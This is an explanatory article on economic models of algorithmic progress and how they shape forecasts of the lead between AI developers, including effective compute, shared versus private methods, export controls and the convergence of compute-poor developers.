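# Endogenous and exogenous algorithmic progress in models of AI leads

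## What a lead in AI is and how algorithmic progress enters it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a developer's lead is how far its best system is ahead of a rival's. The rivals may be companies, or countries whose companies compete. A lead can come from more computing power or from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Chips are fairly easy to model because they have to be bought. Methods are harder to model because they are information, which can spread through published papers or departing employees, and two research teams can think of the same method at about the same time. Modelers must therefore assume something about where better methods come from, and their forecast of the lead depends heavily on that assumption.

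Economists call algorithmic progress exogenous if a model takes it as given, so that no developer's decisions alter it, and endogenous if the model derives it from what developers do, chiefly how much research they carry out. If better methods reach every developer regardless of what any of them does, a developer with more chips is ahead only in chips. If each developer has to find its own methods, the one with more chips can do more research, find more methods and perhaps pull further ahead.

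### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute (C) is the number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model. Research compute (R) is the computing power it spends on finding better methods, both on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Research compute is probably the larger of the two at a leading company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that speed up AI research, cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released product. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. It found no data on the share used to run AI systems that do research.

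Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, relative to a base year. If a developer can match a base-year model with a tenth of the compute, its A has risen from 1 to 10. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The compute needed to match GPT-2 on one simple measure, how well a model predicts text after its initial training, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With 2019 as the base year, A in 2026 is 700, having grown about 2.5-fold a year. The word "algorithmic" is a little loose, because A also counts better training data, which cuts the compute a developer needs just as new algorithms do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in a newsletter essay that much of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

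Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency, A, times training compute, C. It is the amount of compute a developer using base-year methods would need to build the same model. Suppose a leader trains with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and has an efficiency of 10, while a follower trains with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and has an efficiency of 5. The leader's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ and the follower's is 1 × 10²⁶. The follower has half the leader's training compute but only a quarter of its effective compute, because its efficiency is also half the leader's.

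*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a partial check on whether this product tracks AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR that gives the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes share nearly the same methods, so C varies while A stays nearly constant. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Once each family and benchmark had its own baseline, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as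 decisive, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Still, if the pattern holds, doubling effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor wherever a developer starts, which is a good reason to compare developers by ratios rather than differences.

Using a single number A assumes that a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run, but some methods save much more in large runs than in small ones.

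### Where gains come from and whom they reach

The terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" describe what makes A rise. Whether other developers benefit from one developer's better method is a separate question. Gains are shared if they reach every developer, and private if they stay with the developer that made them.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes two properties of a good. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. An AI chip is excludable, and it is also rival because it cannot run two companies' experiments at the same moment. A training method is nonrival because any number of companies can use it at once. Whether it is excludable depends on secrecy, the law and how hard the method is to guess. Developers can therefore always share a method in principle, however much research it took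 to find.

The two choices give four combinations, three of which have recognizable examples in writing on AI. The Epoch AI essay describes an earlier paper by the same writer, in which efficiency grew exponentially and depended only on time. This implied that every lab had equally good software on any given date, which the essay calls "clearly false". Whitfill and colleagues let efficiency grow with the compute spent on experiments, and apply the model to OpenAI's own compute from 2018 onwards. Their equation does not include other companies' research. Cunningham and colleagues say their model can represent either a whole economy or a single AI firm. In the first case, research everywhere adds to one common stock of methods.

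The fourth combination, exogenous but private, is the least natural but easy to build. A forecaster could fit a separate trend line to each developer's past efficiency and extend both lines. If one line rises threefold a year and the other 2.5-fold, the ratio between them grows by 20% a year, whatever either developer decides.

| | Shared: gains reach every developer | Private: gains stay with one developer |
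|---|---|---|
| Exogenous: efficiency rises whatever developers do | Efficiency depends only on the date and is equal at all labs (the earlier model described by Epoch AI) | Each lab has its own fixed trend line (a hypothetical forecast) |
| Endogenous: efficiency rises because of research | Research across the economy raises one common A (Cunningham and colleagues, economy-wide reading) | OpenAI's experiments raise OpenAI's A (Whitfill and colleagues) |

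Discussions of AI leads usually contrast two diagonally opposite cells of this table, "exogenous and shared" and "endogenous and private". These cells differ in both assumptions, so evidence about one assumption is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. For example, a finding that efficiency rises faster when companies spend more on research would be evidence that progress is endogenous, but it would not by itself show how that spending affects leads. If the companies publish everything they find, the follower gains as much from the leader's spending as the leader does. Similarly, a follower reproducing a new method within weeks is evidence that progress is shared, but not that the method would have been found without the leader's research.

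Algorithmic progress can also be partly shared and partly private. A spillover is the part of one developer's gains that another gets without having to discover it. Romer recounts that the economist Zvi Griliches, writing about industrial research in 1979, split a firm's knowledge into an excludable part, which the firm builds up on purpose, and a nonexcludable part, which arises as a side effect. Similarly, an AI company may keep its training recipe secret but sell access to the finished model, which lets rivals study what the model does.

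### Three ways to measure a lead

The most direct measure of a lead is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. In the example above, this ratio is 4.

The log gap, written G, is the natural logarithm of that ratio, here 1.39. It holds the same information, but it turns multiplication into addition, and so it separates the two sources of the lead. With the subscript 1 for the leader and 2 for the follower,

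G = ln(A₁/A₂) + ln(C₁/C₂).

In the example, each term is 0.69, so methods and training compute each contribute half of the lead (in logs). Algorithmic progress enters the lead only through the methods term. If both developers always have the same methods, that term is zero, however fast the methods improve.

The time lag is how long ago the leader had the effective compute that the follower has now. If the leader's effective compute has grown at a steady rate since then, the lag is the log gap divided by the leader's logarithmic growth rate. A leader whose effective compute grows tenfold a year has a growth rate of ln 10, or 2.30, so a log gap of 1.39 means a lag of 0.60 years, or about seven months.

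The time lag can move while the other two stand still, and the other way round:

| Case | Leader's growth in effective compute | Ratio | Log gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10-fold a year | 4.0 | 1.39 | 7.2 months |
| Growth speeds up, ratio unchanged | 100-fold a year | 4.0 | 1.39 | 3.6 months |
| Growth slows down, lag unchanged | 3-fold a year | 1.9 | 0.66 | 7.2 months |

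In the second case, the follower still has a quarter of the leader's effective compute. Its lag has fallen from seven months to less than four only because effective compute is growing faster for both. In the third case, the lag in months is unchanged, but the follower has closed about half of the log gap.

Outsiders mostly see the time lag, because they can estimate it from release dates and some measure of capability. Estimating the ratio requires figures for training compute, which, as Epoch AI notes, are often unknown. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, observers noticed that it had taken only months. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level only if the follower now grows as fast as the leader did. A follower that starts seven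 months behind, with a quarter of the leader's effective compute, and grows threefold a year needs about fifteen months to reach the leader's current level.

### From Solow to Jones

The vocabulary of exogenous and endogenous progress comes from the economics of growth. In 1956 Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, studied how an economy accumulates capital. Technical progress came in near the end, as one of several extensions. He multiplied output by a factor that rises over time,

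Y = A(t) F(K, L),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A(t) is the level of technology. In the case he worked out, A(t) grows exponentially at a fixed rate, and nothing that anyone in the model does can change the rate. Every firm can also use all of it, as Romer later pointed out. Solow's economy therefore belongs in the exogenous and shared corner of the table.

This was still the conventional treatment in the early 1980s. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel Prize, recalls that the models taught to graduate students left no way for anything else in the economy to influence productivity growth. Romer's 1990 model derived progress from research that people undertake for profit. In the notation Jones uses, new knowledge appears at the rate

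dA/dt = θHA,

where H is the skilled labour in research and θ is its productivity. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of knowledge is θH, so an economy that doubles its research effort doubles its growth rate for good.

In Romer's founding model of endogenous progress, however, progress is shared, because he assumed that anyone doing research has free access to the entire stock of knowledge. In his example, the inventor of a widget can use a patent to keep the profits by stopping others from making widgets, but cannot stop the inventor of a "wodget" from reading the patent and using what it teaches in further research.

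In Romer's equation, growth is proportional to research effort, so growth should accelerate as research effort keeps rising. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model in which ideas can get harder to find. Later evidence supports his argument. Chip density has doubled about every two years, but a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones summarizes the study in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

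With research compute as the input, the Jones equation for algorithmic efficiency is

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. On the right:

- θ is the productivity of research, a constant that sets the overall scale.
- R is research compute. In the original setting it was the number of researchers.
- λ says how much more progress a developer gets at a given moment by doing more research at that moment. If λ is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress. If λ is below 1 it brings less than twice, for instance because teams running side by side repeat each other's experiments.
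- A is the efficiency already reached, which affects how easy the next gain is.
- β says how fast ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θR^λ/A^β. If β is 0, past progress does not slow the growth rate, and if λ is also 1, this is Romer's equation. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage gain from a fixed amount of research. Estimates of β in Jones's 2019 review range from about 1/4 for semiconductors to about 1 for data on individual firms and about 3 for the whole economy. Older papers often write φ for 1−β.

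The ratio λ/β, written r, measures the returns to research. According to Epoch AI, doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles at r = 1 and quadruples at r = 2.

What R should include is debatable. Whitfill and colleagues count only the compute for experiments because they think compute, not labour, is the bottleneck, though they concede that this is contestable. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of effort. An equation that uses only compute leaves out human researchers, which is misleading unless their number grows in step with compute.

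The equation is also silent on whose research and whose efficiency it describes. Let R be the research of all developers together and A a common stock, and progress is endogenous and shared. Give each developer i its own copy,

dAᵢ/dt = θ Rᵢ^λ Aᵢ^(1−β),

and progress is endogenous and private. The parameters can be identical in both versions. Only in the second does a developer's own research compute affect its lead in methods.

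## The view that efficiency gains are free and shared

The simplest way to model algorithmic progress is to give every developer the same algorithmic efficiency on any given date, whether or not it does research. This assumption is not literally true, as the Epoch AI essay pointed out, but a modeler can defend it as an approximation if differences in methods are small or short-lived compared with differences in compute.

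### Why methods might reach everyone

Some of the most valuable methods of recent years were published openly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on small models with estimates from other papers to reconstruct the efficiency gains in language models up to 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, published in 2022, contributed another 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so on this estimate a developer could have got most of the progress from two papers. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than current models. Gundlach and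 colleagues also found that both methods save more compute in larger training runs, so a method available to everyone can still benefit the leader more.

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" that hires from one small pool. An employer can stop a departing researcher from taking documents, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed. This channel has limits, because much of a lab's skill belongs to teams that have worked together for years, and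 one person cannot take all of it. Companies also go to court. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI extracted confidential information from job candidates.

A developer that releases a model for download also reveals its design. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a review of recent designs, notes that the French company Mistral adopted the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 for Mistral 3 Large. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the one new component of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open model, is essentially the same as one in Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model. These designs are worth copying, since the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. But DeepSeek cannot study OpenAI's architecture the way OpenAI can study DeepSeek's.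 When the followers publish their designs and the leaders do not, open release does more to keep the leaders from missing advances than to help the followers catch up.

Finally, several companies may find the same savings independently. After DeepSeek came close to American models at a lower reported cost, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that American companies would soon achieve similar savings (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025). He thought they would do so without copying DeepSeek, because their own costs were falling along the same trend.

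DeepSeek's costs are a small test of the common-trend view. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* calculates that the final training run for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by the time of DeepSeek's V3. This assumes the usual trend, in which better algorithms halve training costs every eight months and chips also get cheaper. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3, so the trend alone predicted the cost to within a factor of two. However, DeepSeek also did plenty of its own research. It reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, far more than it needed for that training run, and Amodei points out that companies use their extra chips mainly to develop ideas. DeepSeek's costs are therefore good evidence that a follower kept up with the trend, but they do little to show that it could have done so without its own research.

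Algorithmic progress may be nearly free for any one developer, even though the field as a whole has to do the research. Suppose ten developers of equal size do all the research and share everything they find. If one of them stops, shared progress slows by a tenth or less, and that developer still benefits from the others' work. Algorithmic progress is therefore close to exogenous for each developer. This approximation gets worse as research concentrates in fewer companies.

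### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose, then, that better methods do reach everyone at once. It might seem that this would level the field. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that it need not, using a model with two steps from money to performance. A developer that invests i dollars gets a compute budget of b operations:

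b = f_h(i).

The function f_h is the price performance of hardware, or how much compute a dollar buys. The developer then trains a model with that budget and gets performance p, a direct measure such as accuracy on a test set:

p = f_a(b).

The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency. It is a whole curve here, not a single number like A. Putting the steps together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. The same money buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces a better model. Every developer has the same two functions, so developers differ only in how much they invest.

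An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model, for the largest investor as much as for anyone else.

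Hypothetical figures from Amodei illustrate both effects. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Suppose a new method then doubles efficiency for everyone. The access effect is that a score of 40% now costs $5 million. The performance effect is that a developer that still spends $10 million now scores about 46%, because a doubling is worth about six points on this scale. A rival that still spends $1 million also gains about six points, going from 20% to 26%, and remains 20 points behind.

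Pilz and colleagues apply the model to three kinds of developer: large compute investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little. They imagine a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes a threshold that nobody can reach at the start. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach it first, then the mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals. By the time an individual can train a model with Capability X, however, the large investors have models well past the threshold and may have found other capabilities that nobody else has.

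Pilz and colleagues assume that investments stay constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. At any date, performance rises with investment, so the largest investor has the best model and crosses each new performance threshold first. Better methods change when developers cross a threshold but not the order in which they cross it. Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that large investors can keep pioneering new capabilities even while older ones spread. Dropping the assumption of constant investment strengthens this conclusion, because large investors have historically raised their spending much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

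Commentators made the same argument when DeepSeek's models appeared. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim co-wrote, notes that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even more powerful models. It adds that this assumes the companies had not already made similar discoveries and kept them private. If they had, DeepSeek's publications gave them nothing new, and DeepSeek had been closing a gap in methods that the common-trend view assumes does not exist.

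### The ratio and the time lag

Pilz and colleagues establish who is ahead but not by how much, since their curves have no particular slope. Effective compute, A times C, gives a definite answer. Again let the subscript 1 stand for the leader and 2 for the follower. If both have the same efficiency A, then

A C₁ / (A C₂) = C₁ / C₂.

Both developers have the same efficiency, so the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of their training compute. If their training compute grows at the same rate, this ratio stays constant, whether methods improve quickly or not at all.

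The time lag, τ, does depend on how fast methods improve. Suppose that efficiency grows at the logarithmic rate g_A and the leader's training compute at the rate g_C. A time τ ago, the leader's effective compute was its present level, A C₁, times e^(−(g_A + g_C)τ). By the definition of the lag, this equals the follower's present level:

A C₂ = A C₁ e^(−(g_A + g_C)τ).

A cancels again. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

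τ = ln(C₁/C₂) / (g_A + g_C).

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's training compute, algorithms improve threefold a year, and both developers' training compute grows fourfold a year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the follower lags the leader by ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If algorithms improve ninefold a year instead, effective compute grows 36-fold a year and the lag falls to about 8 months, though the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

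| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Ratio of effective compute | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 10 | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 10 | 11 months |
| 9-fold | 36-fold | 10 | 8 months |

An observer who saw only the falling lag might credit the follower with better research, but in this model the follower has done nothing.

The formula also implies that large differences in compute give only moderate leads. In the threefold case, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 11 months, a hundredfold advantage 22 months and a thousandfold advantage 33 months. Export controls on chips that hold a rival to a tenth of the leader's compute therefore delay it by 11 months in this model, and tightening them to a hundredth adds only another 11. Faster algorithmic progress shortens both delays. It also shortens the time between when a large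 investor discovers a dangerous capability and when less careful developers can reproduce it. This period concerns Pilz and colleagues most, because governments and companies have only that long to prepare defenses.

### Meek models

One of the best-known arguments for convergence also assumes shared progress, which is surprising if shared progress does not change the ratio. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose budget grows exponentially with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. They conclude that the meek developer's models will eventually be nearly as good as the leader's.

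In their model both developers start with $1,000, enough for roughly 10²⁰ operations. Three factors then drive growth:

- Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year for both developers.
- Algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year for both developers.
- The leader also increases its investment by a factor of 3.57 a year.

The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) without any extra spending, while the leader's grows about 14-fold. As before, the shared factors cancel in the ratio of the leader's compute to the meek developer's, which grows 3.57-fold a year because the leader keeps raising its budget.

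So far the meek developer is doing badly. The convergence comes from how Gundlach and colleagues measure performance. They use loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and take its relation to effective compute, written C in their equation, from earlier research on scaling:

L = 1.7 + 1070 C^(−0.155).

More compute lowers the loss, but never below 1.7, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Both developers approach this floor. The leader gets close to it sooner and then has little left to gain, while hardware and algorithms keep carrying the meek developer towards it. With these figures the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. The other two measures of the lead keep growing:

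| Years since budgets were equal | Ratio of effective compute | Time lag | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 years | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 | 1.4 years | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 2.4 years | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 4.8 years | 0.09 |

After ten years, the meek developer's gap in loss is less than half what it was after three, yet the developer is almost five years behind the leader and has a tiny fraction of its effective compute. Shared progress is essential to this result, because a developer on a fixed budget would not improve without better hardware and algorithms, but shared progress alone does not close the gap.

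The gap closes because of the floor, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT. They prove that two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates will converge on any performance measure that rises smoothly with compute up to some limit. On a measure without a limit, the developers generally converge only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow. Whether the gap closes can therefore depend on the measure. For example, an engineer who gives an AI coding tasks of a fixed length cares how often it succeeds. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so the cheap model eventually becomes nearly as useful as the expensive one. Another engineer may want to hand over the longest coding task that the AI can manage with tolerable reliability. That length has no obvious limit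 and seems to rise roughly as a power of effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. Even where there is a limit, the gap can widen for years before it narrows, and in direct competition a slightly better model may win most of the time. Shared progress removes the methods term, ln(A₁/A₂), from a lead but leaves the compute term unchanged. A prediction of full convergence therefore needs a further premise, such as a limit on useful performance or a leader whose compute stops growing faster than its rivals'.

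### If some progress is private

Both groups of researchers acknowledge that equal access is a simplification. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, which is much slower than publishing a paper. They also think large investors often discover methods first, because these investors can afford large teams and attract top researchers, and that this widens the gap.

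Fogelson and colleagues concede that a leading company may keep its innovations from the rest of the industry. This could substantially slow a meek developer, one on a fixed budget, and weaken the mechanism by which it catches up. They put yearly growth at 1.36-fold for hardware, 2.8-fold for algorithmic efficiency and about 3-fold for the leader's investment. At those rates, a meek developer progresses at about 55% of the leader's speed, so after ten years it stands where the leader stood after five and a half. If the leader keeps some methods to itself and the meek developer's algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.4-fold a year, its speed falls to about 26% of the leader's, and after ten years it stands where the leader stood after little more than two and a half.

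Fogelson and colleagues reply that their long-run result holds as long as shared progress does not stop completely. That is true for measures with a limit, since a developer whose effective compute keeps growing will eventually approach the limit. But the result is little help over the few years that most forecasts of AI competition cover. In the earlier example, the leader has a tenfold compute advantage and effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the leader's private methods also make it three times as efficient as the follower, its effective compute is 30 times the follower's, and the lag rises from 11 months to 16. The extra delay remains about five months if the private advantage stays at a factor of three, but if that advantage grows, the lead grows too, even when the two developers' training compute grows at the same rate.

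## The view that each developer's gains come from its own research compute

A developer's private advantage in methods lasts only if something keeps renewing it, most likely research compute. AI researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new method will save compute, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Each comparison uses chips, so a developer with more chips can run more comparisons. If it keeps its findings private, its advantage in compute should become an advantage in methods.

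### The argument from experiments

Egan (2025) makes this argument about countries in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, deploy them widely and run the experiments that lead to better methods. Egan expects these advantages to produce "a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development" that makes the gap ever harder to close. On this view, the American lead should widen if technical trends hold and export controls increasingly hinder China.

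Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, makes the most explicit link from compute to methods. It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which turn up more algorithmic improvements, and concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". This is partly a reply to critics of export controls, who worry that a shortage of chips will push Chinese companies to find better methods. Anthropic agrees that these companies innovate, but holds that better methods multiply the effect of compute and cannot replace it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, because they would hold back its competitors. That is a reason to check its argument about compute, which is easy to assess separately from the policy.

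Neither source claims that methods stay secret. Egan notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI released o1, that R1 performed about as well, and that many people believe it drew on OpenAI's know-how. Anthropic says that Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting chips in overseas data centers and training on the outputs of American models. Both make a claim about what a compute advantage would do if methods leaked less. The simplest way to examine that claim is to assume that nothing leaks.

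### Two developers that share nothing

In the private version of the Jones equation, each developer i has its own efficiency and raises it only through its own research:

dAᵢ/dt = θ Rᵢ^λ Aᵢ^(1−β).

As before, λ is how strongly extra research speeds up progress at a given moment, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit this equation to data, give an exact solution for β above zero. Multiplying both sides by βAᵢ^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of Aᵢ^β and removes A from the right:

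d(Aᵢ^β)/dt = βθ Rᵢ^λ.

Adding up these changes from time 0 to time t gives

Aᵢ(t)^β = Aᵢ(0)^β + βθ Sᵢ(t).

Here Sᵢ(t) is the integral of Rᵢ^λ over the period, which is roughly all the research the developer has done since time 0.

Now suppose that the leader (1) always has c times the research compute of the follower (2). Then S₁ is c^λ times S₂, and

(A₁/A₂)^β = [A₁(0)^β + βθ c^λ S₂] / [A₂(0)^β + βθ S₂].

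As research accumulates, the starting values matter less and less, and the right side approaches c^λ. Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives the ratio of efficiency in the long run:

A₁/A₂ → c^(λ/β) = c^r.

If the leader also has c times the follower's training compute, the ratio of effective compute approaches c × c^r, or c^(1+r).

| Returns to research (r) | Long-run ratio of effective compute, c = 2 | Long-run ratio of effective compute, c = 10 |
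|---|---|---|
| 0 (research makes no difference) | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 |

A tenfold advantage in chips gives a tenfold lead in effective compute if methods are shared, but a hundredfold lead if methods are private and r = 1. On a log scale, half of the hundredfold lead comes from the chips used for training and half from methods that the leader's other chips helped it find. So the holders of this view are right that a compute advantage adds to a developer's lead in more than one way.

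### Why the lead stops widening

The lead eventually levels off, however. A developer's efficiency grows at the rate θR^λ/A^β. The leader has the larger R, so at first it grows faster. But as its A rises above the follower's, each further percentage gain takes more research. Once (A₁/A₂)^β has reached c^λ, the two effects cancel and both developers improve at the same rate. If λ and β are both 1, for instance, a leader with ten times the research compute ends up with ten times the efficiency. A 1% gain then takes it ten times as much research compute as it takes the follower, so the leader needs its whole compute advantage to keep its lead from shrinking.

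The ceiling disappears if β is zero, because past progress then doesn't slow the leader. The log gap in methods grows at the rate θ(R₁^λ − R₂^λ), which never falls if both developers maintain their research. Suppose λ is 1, the leader has ten times the research compute, and the follower's efficiency improves by 10% a year. The leader's efficiency then improves about 2.6-fold a year, and after ten years the ratio between them exceeds 5,000. This case best fits the word "compounds", but it requires that ideas not get harder to find. That conflicts with the growth record of industrialized countries, which led Jones to modify Romer's model, and with later evidence from chips.

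A lead can also keep widening if c keeps rising. At r = 1, each doubling of c quadruples the long-run ratio of effective compute. Anthropic expects the compute gap to grow, citing an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If better models bring in more revenue and that revenue pays for more chips, the lead reinforces itself, but through buying chips rather than discovering methods. AI systems that do the research could create another feedback loop, since better methods would let a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips.

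How quickly the lead approaches its ceiling depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio r. If both developers start with equal methods, the leader's efficiency initially grows c^λ times as fast as the follower's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of how AI companies divide their compute among customers, research and safety, uses an exponent of 1/2 for the effect of research compute on progress in capability. With that exponent, four times the compute doubles the pace, and ten times roughly triples it. With λ at 1, ten times the compute would mean ten times the pace.

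### What happens to a head start

If two developers have equal research compute, then c is 1 and c^r is 1 whatever the value of r. Any difference in their methods therefore fades, even if the follower never copies anything. In the solution above, equal research adds the same amount to A^β for both developers, so the difference between A₁^β and A₂^β stays fixed while both grow. If β is 1 and the leader starts with an efficiency of 10 against the follower's 5, the leader will have 55 when the follower has 50, and 505 when the follower has 500. The leader's advantage shrinks from 100% to 10% and then to 1%.

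The table below shows the efficiency ratio in both situations. Research compute triples every year, and so does the follower's efficiency, as expected when r is 1 and growth has reached a steady rate.

| Years | Leader has 10 times the research compute, λ = β = 1 | The same, λ = β = 0.5 | Equal research compute, leader starts at double the efficiency, λ = β = 1 | The same, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
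| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Long run | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

When β is smaller, a compute advantage takes longer to show up in methods and a head start takes longer to fade. If β = 0, a head start lasts forever at a constant ratio.

A head start measured in months can last longer than one measured as a ratio. The leader is ahead by a fixed amount of accumulated research, and the lag in methods is the time that much research takes. If research compute never grows, the lag never shrinks, although the ratio still approaches 1 because progress slows for both developers. If research compute triples every year, the same research takes less and less time. In the table's case with λ = β = 1, the lag is about four months after one year and just over one month after two.

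On the private view, a developer sustains its lead only by continuing to have more research compute than its rivals. Being early gives no lasting advantage in methods, and a former leader whose rival now has twice its research compute will eventually fall behind. Egan's conclusion that the United States should protect its compute advantage fits the equation well. Under the equation, a temporary lead entrenches itself only if the leader can use it to get more compute.

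### How far behind the follower is in time

In the long run, the time lag does not depend on r at all. Suppose that research and training compute both grow at the logarithmic rate g for both developers, and that the leader has c times as much of each. The follower then has the research and training compute that the leader had at a time ln(c)/g ago. Since it discovers methods in the same way, it also has the methods that the leader had then. The follower is simply a delayed copy of the leader:

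τ = ln(c)/g.

A larger r increases both the ratio of the developers' effective compute and the rate at which effective compute grows. These effects cancel, so the lag doesn't change. If the same methods reached both developers at once, the lag would be shorter by a factor of 1 + r.

For example, Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. With private methods, the lag would be ln 11 / ln 3.3 years, or about 24 months. With shared methods and r = 1, it would be about 12 months. Anthropic thinks that better policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the range between these two cases, but it gives no derivation, so the match may be a coincidence. The calculation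 treats each country as a single developer. If American companies divide their compute more evenly than Chinese companies do, the compute ratio between the two countries' leading companies is smaller than 11.

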